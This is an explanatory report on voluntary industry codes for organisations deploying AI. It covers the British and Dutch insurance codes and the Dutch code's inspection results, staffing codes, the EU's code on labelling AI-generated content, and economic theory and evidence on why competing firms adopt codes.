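# Do industry association codes change how AI deployers behave?

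## What is an association code, and what would count as it working?

An association code is a written set of conduct rules that a trade or professional association issues for its members. A trade association is a non-profit body of competing businesses in one industry. Members join by choice and fund the association, which lobbies for them and offers services such as training and group discounts. Chemical manufacturers in the United States adopted Responsible Care, a well-known code, in 1989, and the oil, textile and forestry associations followed within about five years. Codes tend to appear where the public judges a whole industry by its worst companies. Researchers call this shared reputation a reputation commons.

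Associations now offer similar codes and guidance to organisations that use AI. Supporters expect these codes to improve practice sooner than legislation can, while critics suspect that they mostly make members look good. Researchers have measured the effects of older codes far more closely, so most of the available numbers come from other industries. To interpret those numbers correctly, readers need to know what members agree to do under a code and what result would count as success.

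### An employer buys a CV-screening tool

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a vendor is a company that builds or sells the system. If an employer receives more applications than its staff can read and buys software to rank the CVs, the employer is the deployer and the software company is the vendor. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's closest term for a vendor is "provider".

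The vendor knows how the ranking works, but the employer decides which vacancies to use it for, where to set the cut-off and whether a person looks at the rejected applications. The Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a British trade association, wrote a buyer's guide to such tools with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body. In it, the Confederation points out that the duty not to discriminate falls on the recruiter or employer, not on the vendor.

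A vendor's test results may not show whether the employer is meeting that duty. Many vendors apply the American "four-fifths rule", which flags a tool if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 84% and the tool passes. But British law does not use this test, and REC warns that a smaller, persistent gap may still need a justification. To check whether it is meeting the duty, an employer has to run the tool on its own applicants and compare the selection rates of the groups.

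It is unclear how many employers do so. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and told employers to expand their monitoring for bias. The employers who gave evidence had volunteered, so they may well be more careful than average. In the EU, most of the AI Act's binding duties for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

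### What codes ask for

The REC guide is at the loose end of the range. Strictly speaking, it is guidance rather than a code, and it lets recruiters decide how far to apply it. A statement of principles that members sign is a little firmer. *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's review of American environmental codes, arranges them as a series of steps: members declare a commitment, then adopt a policy, set targets, audit themselves and finally publish the results.

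The codes she compares differ a good deal. The textile manufacturers' code was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part. One provision asked participants only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. The chemical distributors' association made its code a condition of membership and required members to stop selling to customers whose practices conflicted with it. From 1999 it also sent an outside company to audit members on site. This is third-party certification, a check of compliance by a body that is neither the member nor the association.

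Even a strict association can discipline only its own members. In 1985 the American Direct Marketing Association began keeping a list of people who did not want telemarketing calls. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) reports that any sanctions could apply only to the association's members, and that the government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote binding rules. The strength of a scheme's rules also seems to depend on who sponsors it. *Institutional design of ecolabels* (2020), a comparison of 189 environmental labels, found that industry-sponsored labels had the weakest rules and independent labels had the strongest. This finding covers only the written rules, and companies under weak rules may still behave well.

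A further difference lies in what the rules are about. Input rules tell a member to have or do something, such as writing a policy or naming a responsible person. Outcome rules concern results, such as error rates or the number of complaints upheld. The REC guide contains some of each. It tells recruiters to identify who has overall responsibility for a tool, which takes an afternoon, and also to "agree acceptable limits for disparity between groups", which they cannot enforce without measuring something. (The guide lets each recruiter choose the limit.)

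The older codes relied heavily on input rules. Nash found that they set no performance standards, apart from requiring some members to obey the law. Outside checks were similarly limited. An auditor could confirm that a chemical distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but several large manufacturers wanted to know how distributors actually unloaded them, so they negotiated a separate inspection. An outcome rule would be based on the number of spills.

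Outcome rules are not foolproof either, because the result depends on who counts the outcomes. TRUSTe, a private organisation that certified websites' privacy practices, received 3,416 complaints over several years from January 2003. According to Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, TRUSTe concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. If members had been judged by the number of complaints upheld against them, every one of those websites would have had a perfect record. Article 95 of the AI Act, *Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, allows organisations representing deployers to write voluntary codes and calls for "clear objectives and key performance indicators", but it does not say who should do the measuring.

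### What can follow from a code

Suppose a recruiters' association uses its code to tell members to test their screening tools for bias. The code's supporters hope that members who never tested will start doing so. The code effect is the change in practice that would not have happened without the code.

There are reasons to expect a code to change how companies behave. The OECD argues that an industry knows its own technology and can revise its rules quickly, and that companies may comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Its evidence is less persuasive than its reasoning because the 23 case studies leave out areas where self-regulation had failed, and most had no independent evaluation.

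The same code can also affect members very differently. Nash describes interviews in 1995 with 16 mid-sized chemical firms about their industry's code. Some firms said it had changed little beyond their paperwork, and others used it mainly to promote a good environmental reputation. A more committed group treated it as a tool for improving their practices, and the most enthusiastic described a new way of thinking. Yet all 16 had set up audits of the carriers that transported their chemicals. These are the firms' own accounts, but they suggest that whether a code "works" may be too coarse a question.

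A code can be useful even if no member changes anything. If only employers that already test their tools can join, applicants and clients learn from membership which employers test theirs.

A company may also sign or announce a code without changing the practice it covers, which is called symbolic adoption. An example close to AI comes from online advertising, where an alliance of industry associations wrote privacy principles for companies that track web users. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, studied about 10,000 of the most visited websites and found no effect of alliance membership on privacy and security. However, only about 1% of the sites were members, and she cautions that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers measure privacy.

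Finally, practice can get worse because outside pressure eases. A regulator may postpone new rules once an industry has a code, and customers may stop asking questions. The OECD lists heading off formal regulation among the benefits to industry. If the code is weaker than the law it displaced, all companies end up less careful, including those that never joined. This result is the hardest to detect because a comparison of members with non-members will miss it if pressure has eased on both, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the displaced law.

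### Two meanings of "signal"

Economists often use "signal" to mean a mark that gives outsiders accurate information because poor performers cannot easily obtain it. People who call a code "just a signal" usually mean nearly the opposite, that it reveals nothing about conduct.

A code's logo can distinguish good performers from poor ones only if it is worth more than good performers spend to earn it and less than poor performers would have to spend. This standard account comes from the economist Michael Spence, whose example was a college diploma, and *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) applies it to companies. In an invented example, the logo brings an employer £20,000 of extra business. An employer that already tests its tools would spend £10,000 to pass the audit, and one that has never tested would spend £30,000, so only the first has a reason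 to join. If the association replaces the audit with a signature, both can join for almost nothing, and customers can no longer use the logo to tell them apart.

Edelman derives a plain test from the rules of probability. Write *t* for a trustworthy company and *s* for holding the mark. Seeing the mark should raise an outsider's confidence only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*),

that is, if trustworthy companies hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe's seal failed. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading websites, Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* put the share of untrustworthy sites at 5.4% among those with the seal and 2.5% among the rest. A careful user should have taken the seal as a mild warning. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the tendency of poor performers to join a scheme that will hide their performance. A rival seal with somewhat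 stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did appear to carry some positive information.

Edelman suggests that companies can keep using an empty mark if some users are naïve or slow to learn, because early, reputable members build trust in the mark, which later members use up. Outsiders may also struggle to tell schemes apart. Darnall and Carmin (2005), in *Greener and cleaner*, sorted American voluntary environmental programmes into four types of differing rigour, and noted that there was little information for distinguishing them.

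Informing outsiders and improving practice are aims in tension. King and colleagues studied 7,899 American manufacturing plants and ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard certified by outside auditors. Certified plants were more likely to have a working management system, so certification was informative about that. But they also tended to have worse environmental performance than their industry peers, perhaps because weaker plants had more to gain from such a system and from showing that they were trying. A standard that helps weak performers will attract them, so its certificate cannot identify the best performers. An association may therefore have to choose whether its code is mainly for informing outsiders or for improving practice.

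### Separating the code from the company it keeps

Members and non-members may differ in ways that existed before the code or would exist without it, which is called selection. Selection can make a code look more effective than it is, when careful organisations join first, or make it look harmful, when careless ones do. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than non-participants. That finding alone could mean that joining made firms complacent or that weaker firms joined.

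This example shows how much a simple comparison can mislead. It uses invented figures for the share of employers that test their AI tools.

| Invented figures | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (before the code, future members) | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Non-members | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 25 points | −5 points |

The association could truthfully announce that its members are 25 points ahead of non-members. But they were 30 points ahead before the code existed, and they have since improved half as much as non-members.

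The difference-in-differences method uses the change among non-members to estimate how members would have changed without the code. If members had also gained 10 points, 70% of them would now test their tools. Only 65% do, so the estimated effect of the code is minus 5 points.

That estimate assumes that, without the code, testing rates in both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points. They might not have, because members had less room to improve. The share of members *not* testing fell from 40% to 35%, a drop of one eighth, while the share of non-members not testing fell from 70% to 60%, a drop of one seventh. By this measure, the groups improved at nearly the same pace, and the code looks useless rather than harmful. Non-members may also have copied the code, in which case the comparison misses some of its benefit.

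King and colleagues used a version of this method that accounted for each plant's earlier performance and fixed characteristics. Plants with a working management system improved the following year, but they found no significant evidence that certification itself brought improvement. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove certification has no effect, since most certificates were still recent.

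Some later studies use instrumental variables instead. The researcher looks for something that makes organisations more likely to join. A hypothetical example is being near the association's regional office. If organisations nearer the office also behave better, the researcher can attribute the difference to joining, provided that being near the office has no other connection with their behaviour.

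## Which codes for AI deployers exist, and what do they require?

Researchers can compare a code's members with non-members only if the members are known and someone could notice them breaking the rules. Codes for AI deployers vary widely on both points. Some are pledges that anyone may sign, while at least one is a condition of trade association membership and comes with inspections. Several are not association codes in the strict sense, because a working group, a public register or a scientific academy issued them. The sharpest contrast is in insurance, where British and Dutch codes treat similar technology very differently.

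### A pledge for insurance claims in Britain

In January 2024, 127 specialists launched a voluntary code for the use of AI in handling and settling insurance claims in the UK. Eddie Longworth, director of JEL Consulting, led the work. According to Claims Magazine (2024), the idea grew out of a class action lawsuit alleging that AI had rejected 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

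According to Verisk's launch statement, *A groundbreaking code of conduct for insurance claims handling using AI* (2024), signatories should record, audit and be able to explain decisions that involve AI. A claimant who disputes an AI-led decision has a right to hear from a skilled person how the company reached it. UKIM, one of the signatories, notes that the code's five headings (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) deliberately follow government guidance. A company that already followed that guidance may have had little new to do.

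The code covers only claims. In *Crawford becomes signatory to UK conduct code on AI use in claims*, Gangcuangco quotes the working group as acknowledging that insurers were also using AI in pricing, underwriting and fraud detection.

No trade association issued this code, so a company that ignores it has no membership to lose. City AM's *Working group launches code of conduct for insurance market when using AI* reported that it has "no legislative, authorised, or regulatory basis". Individuals and organisations can sign it, including insurers and suppliers. By May 2024 it had over 100 signatories, according to DWF, a law firm that helped to draft it. They included the insurers Allianz, Covea and Ecclesiastical. The total counts both companies and individuals, so it does not show how much of the claims market the code covers.

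Signatories may put the code's logo on their websites and email signatures free of charge, so customers can learn very little from the logo alone. Signatories may still be careful. Verisk, which supplies claims software, said that by adopting the code it would "reinforce our existing dedication" to responsible tools. Taken at face value, this means Verisk was already committed to responsible tools when it adopted the code, so the code did not cause that commitment.

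Some people in the industry doubted that the principles would be very useful in practice. Insurance Times quoted a head of analytics who asked how anyone could translate them into something suitable for every company. Longworth himself told the trade press that the code has a "shelf life" because AI will become ordinary within a few years (Insurance Post, *Longworth’s AI Code of Conduct has a ‘shelf life’*).

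The code of conduct described in Wallace (2024), *Behind the scenes of the newly launched code of conduct*, may have been the first voluntary code specifically for AI in claims. Wallace called its launch an insurance industry first, but Dutch insurers had by then spent three years under binding rules that covered claims handling.

### A binding code for Dutch insurers

The Verbond van Verzekeraars is the trade association of Dutch insurers. Its Ethical Framework for data-driven decisions has applied to all members since 1 January 2021. Members must follow it, according to the association's guide to its binding codes, *Codewijzer Bindende Zelfregulering 2025* (2025). The framework covers accepting customers, setting premiums, detecting fraud and handling claims, whether or not the software counts as AI. In the opening of the association's *Ethisch Kader*, members undertake not to use even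 lawful techniques if they conflict with the framework's principles.

The framework's most important feature for deployers is probably that it applies in full to systems an insurer buys or outsources. The Verbond van Verzekeraars' guide for members, *Toelichting Ethisch Kader 2025* (2025), gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. In 2019 it emerged that some insurers had been recording customers' enquiries, as well as their actual claims, in a shared claims database. Others were counting a customer's past claims, although the database's rules allowed them only to check whether the customer had answered questions truthfully. The insurers' usual product reviews had apparently never caught this.

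The guide also warns members not to assume that having a human reviewer takes a system out of scope. If an algorithm selects which files go to fraud investigators and keeps selecting people from certain population groups, the final results will be skewed even if the investigators judge each file fairly.

One of the association's stated motives is to head off regulation, the benefit to industry that the OECD described. The EU's AI Act treats systems that set prices or assess risks in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those in other lines of insurance, and probably not fraud detection. To keep it that way, the association tells its members in the guide, insurers need to show that they use new technology in the customer's interest.

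The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, praised the framework in its *Speech* (2026), delivered to the association in May. The regulator also warned that politicians might step in if insurers neglected their social responsibilities, and asked whether the growing number of insurers from abroad would follow the framework, which binds only members.

### What the inspectors found

An independent foundation, the Stichting toetsing verzekeraars, checks compliance on the association's behalf. It first tested the Ethical Framework in 2023. It turned the provisions it considered checkable into 28 test points, read each insurer's documents, and interviewed directors and staff. For ten of the points, it looked closely at one of the insurer's riskier systems. It scored each point 0 (absent or inadequate), 1 (partly implemented) or 2 (sufficiently implemented). An insurer failed only if it scored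 0 on a point classed as essential, and then had three months to correct the problem.

The 2023 report *Ethisch Kader voor datagedreven toepassingen*, by the foundation Stichting toetsing verzekeraars, covers 37 insurers. Three failed at first, all because they lacked adequate internal controls on their AI systems and data sources. Two improved and passed a second check. The third declined a second check, so it does not comply with the framework. In total, 36 of the 37 insurers passed.

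However, the association had 123 members. The other 86 had asked for an exemption on the grounds that none of their systems fell under the framework, and all received one. The insurers that passed make up 29% of the whole membership.

Neither percentage is a fair summary. The 37 tested insurers hold 82% of the market, according to *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2024), the annual account of its codes by the insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars. Many of the exempt insurers must be small, then, and some may have had nothing to test. But insurers decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and the foundation saw cases where one insurer had declared a system and another had not declared an apparently similar one. It concluded that it could not say how far the sector as a whole complied.

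An insurer could pass and still have improvements to make. Of the 37 insurers, 31 still had to improve on essential points, and none scored 2 on everything. The insurers received the test points and an interview plan in advance, and committees of the association had commented on the draft test. An announced inspection may prompt an insurer to write a missing policy, which is an improvement, but it is weaker evidence of what staff normally do.

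The association then revised the framework. Since January 2025, members have had to keep a register of the systems it covers, which should make it harder for them to claim an exemption without first checking their systems. The association planned a second round of testing for December 2025 to June 2026.

The 2023 test was a baseline, so it cannot show whether the framework changed anything. Tests of the association's other codes come closer. One binding protocol sets out how insurers should treat customers who fall behind on their premiums. According to the Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2026), only 9 of 94 insurers met it at the first inspection. The rest had a year to improve and made 252 corrections between them. By the end, 88 of the 94 complied.

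There was no comparison group, but the inspections seem the best explanation for these corrections, because the insurers made them after inspectors had told them what was wrong. The corrections also mattered to customers, since common failings included reminder letters that did not explain the consequences of not paying. But making the protocol binding had evidently not been enough to ensure full compliance, because nine in ten insurers were still falling short of it in some way when the inspectors arrived.

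How compliance is checked may matter too. For codes it considers less sensitive, the foundation uses a questionnaire that insurers fill in themselves. In the 2023 round, 97% of 119 insurers complied by this measure. The questionnaires cover different and probably easier codes, and when the foundation checked the answers of ten insurers, all ten passed. Even so, readers would do well to check whether a compliance rate like this one is self-reported.

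### Clauses that can and cannot be checked

Outsiders can check whether an insurer follows point 17 of the foundation's test points. Under this point, when an insurer uses a data-driven system, "it will always be possible to call on human intervention" (translated from the Dutch). A customer can test this by asking to speak to someone, and an insurer that refuses has broken the rule. A journalist or consumer group could repeat the test with other insurers.

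Under point 27, an insurer ensures "an open culture in which employees are encouraged to make ethical considerations". A breach would be hard to prove. An insurer could cite a training day or a speech by the chief executive as evidence of an open culture, and an inspector would have no basis in the rule for rejecting it. A staff survey might help, but someone would first have to decide what score counts as open. Point 27 also calls for a system for reporting harmful effects, and an inspector can check whether that exists.

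Checking some rules requires access to a deployer's internal records. For example, an inspector can ask for an insurer's register of AI systems and compare it with the software the insurer pays for, but a customer can't do this unless the insurer publishes the register.

A checkable rule can also be undemanding. Norm 8 of the Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Ethisch Kader* (2020) begins by committing members to make a considered choice about whether to use biometric data, social media data, location data and the like. An insurer could show that it had made this choice by producing the minutes of a meeting, even if it had decided to use all of them.

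The association concedes in its guide that the framework contains no directly testable requirements, and asks when data quality is sufficient, or when an insurer can be sure enough that a system does not encourage discrimination. Members have to settle such questions themselves and state which interpretation they are using. This flexibility is useful when one framework has to cover both chatbots and premium calculations, but it also means that two insurers can both comply while holding themselves to quite different standards.

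### Staffing, courts and health care

The World Employment Confederation represents private employment services worldwide, including agencies that recruit and supply staff for other companies. It announced its AI code in *WEC adopts Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In a later opinion piece, it described ten principles that it requires members to apply when they develop products and deliver services. Its website still presents the code as one for members to follow.

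On paper, this code is stricter than the REC guide for British recruiters. But the text published by the World Employment Confederation (2023) covers ten principles in two pages, which leaves little room for procedures or thresholds. The REC guide goes into far more detail about what to measure and when. A job applicant might well be better off with an agency that follows the optional guide closely than with one bound by the compulsory principles.

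The closest example in the courts comes from a public register, the Dutch register of court experts (NRGD, 2025), which added a text on AI to its code of conduct in October 2025. Experts who use AI remain fully responsible for the content of their reports. The register also offers a model statement for them to include, and a judge can quickly see whether a report contains one.

The National Academies, a scientific body, published *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025). The code is meant for hospitals and for makers of medical devices, stand-alone AI software and electronic health records. The Academies can persuade these organisations to follow it but cannot expel them, because the Academies are not their trade association. Groups that include technology companies, such as the Information Technology Industry Council and the Coalition for Health AI, have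 also issued frameworks.

### The EU's code on AI-generated content

The document with the best public record of signatories is the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, published in June 2026, which is not an association code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act also requires the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to help bring about codes that put these duties into practice.

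Six independent experts, rather than trade associations, wrote the code. CEPIC's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports that over 180 stakeholders contributed, including associations representing deployers.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) has two sections. Section 1 requires companies that build generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Section 2 is for deployers and covers the labels that people see. An organisation may sign either section or both, but it can't pick individual commitments within a section (European Commission, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). A senior executive has to sign, and the organisation can withdraw later by letter.

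Signing the code is voluntary, but a deployer that doesn't sign must still label its deepfakes and show by other means that it is complying. This makes the code a useful comparison for the other codes, because its signatories are choosing how to meet an existing legal duty, not whether to accept a new one.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and 266 had by 18 November. Of these 266, 219 had signed the deployer section and 103 the section for companies that build the systems, so 56 had signed both and 163 only the deployer section.

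The deployers include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. The 219 entries represent somewhat fewer separate decisions to join, since 14 of them are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media. These deployers must also be a small fraction of the organisations in Europe that publish AI-generated material.

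The list also includes two trade associations, one for Belgian construction firms and one for Hungarian digital companies. The signature form binds the organisation that signs it, so their signatures would not commit their member companies.

A missing label can be hard to spot because viewers may mistake a realistic AI-generated video for a real one. The machine-readable marks in Section 1 could help, since anyone with the right tool could then find AI-generated content that lacks a visible label. How easily outsiders can check deployers therefore depends partly on whether vendors add these marks.

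### The codes compared

The table leaves out the documents from the court register and the National Academies, which have no member companies.

| Code | Issuer | Does membership depend on it? | What an outsider could check | Who checks | On breach | Are signatories public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK claims code (2024) | Working group led by Eddie Longworth | No, there is no membership | Whether a claimant can reach a skilled person | Launch statement names no outside body | Launch statement names no penalty | Some announce it themselves |
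| Dutch Ethical Framework (2021, revised 2025) | Verbond van Verzekeraars | Yes | Whether a customer can reach a person and get an explanation | Stichting toetsing verzekeraars | Time to improve and a second check; the association also has a disciplinary board | It binds all members; the 2023 report lists tested and exempt insurers |
| Staffing principles (2023) | World Employment Confederation | Members must apply them | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | They bind all members |
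| REC guide to hiring tools | REC and a UK government body | No | Little, since the key figures are internal | The recruiter | Nothing under the guide, but discrimination law applies | Nobody signs |
| EU transparency code, deployer section (2026) | Independent experts, under the AI Office | No | Whether known AI-generated content carries a label | Public authorities | Authorities enforce the underlying legal duty | Yes, 219 on 18 November 2026 |

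The Dutch framework is the only association code in the table with a named outside checker and published results. The disciplinary board is a last resort. When some insurers failed a test of another code, on legal expenses insurance, and then took no action, the association sent them written warnings.

The effects of the UK claims code and the REC guide would be the hardest to measure. Companies can follow either without telling anyone, so it would be hard to know which companies to compare. The Dutch framework, by contrast, binds every member of the association, so members can only be compared with Dutch insurers outside it, which may differ in many other ways.

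### Association codes under Article 95

Article 95 of the AI Act covers codes that trade associations write themselves. It requires the AI Office and national governments to encourage such codes, which individual companies may also write. Associations and companies can involve civil society groups and academics, but they don't have to.

*Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, which gives the article's current text, describes two kinds of code. The first voluntarily applies the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to other systems. Those requirements mostly concern how a system is designed and documented, so vendors are usually better placed than deployers to meet them. The second can cover any AI system and explicitly includes commitments by deployers. Its suggested subjects include staff training in AI, energy use, effects on vulnerable people and the EU's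 ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI. A recruiters' association could write a code that commits members to train everyone who uses a screening tool and to check how the tool treats disabled applicants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the article in July 2026 but changed little for associations, which could already write such codes under the original Act. It added small mid-sized companies to the smaller firms whose needs the authorities have to consider.

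The Dutch framework is older than the Act, but it gives some idea of what an Article 95 code might look like. It follows the recommendations of the EU's expert group on AI, which were also a starting point for the Act. But Article 95 calls for performance indicators, and an association that wanted to supply them would have to be more precise about results than the Dutch insurers have been.

A code written under Article 95 would also give members little legal incentive to join. The Commission and a board of national representatives assessed the transparency code and found it adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they are meeting their labelling duties. Article 95 provides for no such assessment, so an association would have to give its members other reasons to join and accept checks.

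## Why would competing companies agree to police one another?

A company that joins a strict code takes on costs that its competitors can avoid, and a code under Article 95 gives it no legal protection in return. Companies have joined demanding codes anyway. The best-developed explanation is that firms in an industry share a reputation, so each is affected by how the others behave. Firms may also hope to head off regulation, or to earn a label that customers value. The motive matters because members who mainly want to reassure the public or a legislature may get what they want without changing how they work.

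### How firms come to share a reputation

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations. The group's reputation matters only when outsiders have partial information about members' past behavior, because with full information they would judge each member on its own record, and with none no member would gain by behaving well.

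Tirole's 1993 working paper of the same title sets out the model. A buyer can give a supplier either a valuable task or a safer one. With an honest supplier the valuable task is worth *H* and the safer one *h*. With a cheat they are worth *D* and *d*, where *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If *p* is the probability that the supplier is honest, the buyer chooses the valuable task when

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*D* ≥ *ph* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

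which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*d* − *D*) / [(*H* − *h*) + (*d* − *D*)].

With invented values of 10, 6, 3 and −3 for *H*, *h*, *d* and *D*, the buyer needs to be at least 60% confident.

If the buyer hasn't heard that a particular supplier cheated, she estimates the risk from how common cheating is in the group. In a mostly honest group, a supplier with a clean record gets the valuable work, so even opportunists have a reason not to cheat. Where cheating is widespread, a clean record earns little, so more suppliers cheat and the buyer's suspicion proves correct.

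In Tirole's example, a temporary rise in cheating can become permanent. Suppliers who cheated have damaged their records, so they have less reason to reform. Newcomers then suffer for what he calls the "original sin of their elders", because buyers can't tell them apart from the old cheats. A short crackdown does not undo the damage, since buyers need several clean periods before they trust the group again. Tirole stresses that this is one example and not a general result, but it suggests that an association would need to keep up a code for years.

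Tirole applied his theory to corrupt officials and to workers within a firm. King, Lenox and Barnett extended it to whole industries in 2002 and called the result a reputation commons. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that such a commons exists when one firm's actions change how people judge another. Like fishermen who share a fishery, each firm bears only part of the damage it does.

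Firms can also suffer together because punishing them all is easier than finding the ones at fault. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. A careful producer had to pay even if its customers trusted it.

Stock prices provide some evidence that these losses are real. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

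### A model with 50 firms

Firms that share a reputation have reason both to want a code and to evade it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an industry has 50 firms. An incident costs the firm at fault £10 million and each of the other 49 £1 million, so the industry loses £59 million. A safeguard costs a firm £0.5 million and cuts its chance of causing an incident by 2 percentage points.

The firm's own expected saving is 2% of £10 million, or £0.2 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so a firm acting alone would not buy it. But the industry's expected saving is 2% of £59 million, or £1.18 million. If all 50 firms buy the safeguard, each ends up £0.68 million better off.

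Each firm would do better still if the other 49 bought the safeguard and it did not. It would lose its own £0.2 million saving but keep the £0.5 million it would have spent, leaving it £0.3 million better off. A firm can free ride in this way by staying out of the code or by signing it and then doing nothing. To prevent this, an association has to offset the £0.3 million gain with penalties or with benefits that only compliant members receive.

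A code does not need every firm to be worthwhile. If *k* firms buy the safeguard, each of them gains, in millions of pounds,

0.2 + 0.02(*k* − 1) − 0.5.

Each member's net gain is zero if 16 firms join and positive from 17 upwards. With 17 members, each gains £0.02 million, while each of the 33 firms outside gains £0.34 million at no cost. The members are better off than they would be without a code, but they may well resent gaining less than the firms outside.

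The safeguard is worth its cost to the industry only if an incident at one firm costs each of the others more than about £0.31 million. Below that, even firms that trusted each other completely would have no reason to require it.

### Heading off regulation

Firms may also accept a code because they fear legislation. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which firms take part because of the threat of legislation.

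If a proposed law would cost each of the 50 firms £2 million and has a 40% chance of passing, each firm expects to lose £0.8 million. It would therefore accept the safeguard's net cost of £0.3 million if that would stop the law. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, the expected loss would be £0.2 million and the firm would refuse. Firms with this motive are therefore unlikely to agree to a code that costs them more than they expect to lose from the law.

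Dawson and Segerson (2003) point out in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that free riding remains a problem when a whole industry faces the threat of legislation, because a firm that stays out of the code also escapes the law. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum number of participants. If they require 45 of an industry's 50 firms to join and exactly 45 do, each member knows that leaving would revive the threat, but the other five still benefit without joining.

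There is some evidence that the threat of regulation changes how firms behave. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms can discourage consumers from organising politically by restraining themselves first. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. But conservation groups can also organise boycotts and lawsuits, so the firms may have been responding to those as well as to the prospect of a law.

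However, firms may not have to do much to remove the threat of regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

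That last finding gives an association a reason to bring everyone in, but also to keep the code easy to meet, since a strict one might drive some members away. The two results are compatible, because firms may improve their practices while a law looks likely and then use a modest code to make it less likely. For an association such as the Dutch insurers', which openly hopes to avoid further regulation, much depends on whether legislators look at what members do or only at whether they have joined.

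### A label worth having

*The Voluntary Environmentalist* (2006), by the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, analyses voluntary programmes as clubs. In economics, a club good is something that many people can enjoy at once but that others can be kept from using, such as a private swimming pool. A respected label that only members may use is a club good, but an industry's general reputation is not, because non-members enjoy it too.

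This could solve the free-riding problem in the 50-firm model. If the label brings each member £0.4 million of extra business, a firm that joins and buys the safeguard gains £0.1 million even if nobody else joins. But a firm that joins and skips the safeguard gains the full £0.4 million, so the association has to check that members have bought it.

Such a label is informative only if it is too difficult or expensive for poor performers to obtain. Barnett and King note that someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must also verify compliance, and that outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Responsible Care originally had no outside certification.

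A label and a shared reputation also partly undermine each other. Customers will pay more for a member's services only if they can tell members from non-members, and once they can, members suffer less for what non-members do. Researchers can test this, because if a code works as a label, members should lose less than non-members when another firm in the industry has an accident.

### Share prices after chemical accidents

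Barnett and King ran this test on the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers at other companies quickly concluded that the disaster would affect them too. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled the lesson that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Five years after Bhopal, the industry's association launched Responsible Care.

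The researchers searched newspapers for accidents between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had killed or injured someone and had not coincided with other important company news. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then looked at the share prices of other firms, drawn from a sample of 735 with chemical operations.

For each firm, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market and compared this with what happened after the accident. The abnormal return on a given day is

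*R* − (*a* + *bM*),

where *R* is the return on the firm's shares, *M* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* come from the firm's record over the previous 254 days. Adding up the abnormal returns over five days gives the gain or loss that the market as a whole does not explain.

Firms that had accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. Other firms in the same industry lost an average of about 0.3% per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount after that. At 1.1%, a company worth £1 billion would lose £11 million because of an accident at another company's plant.

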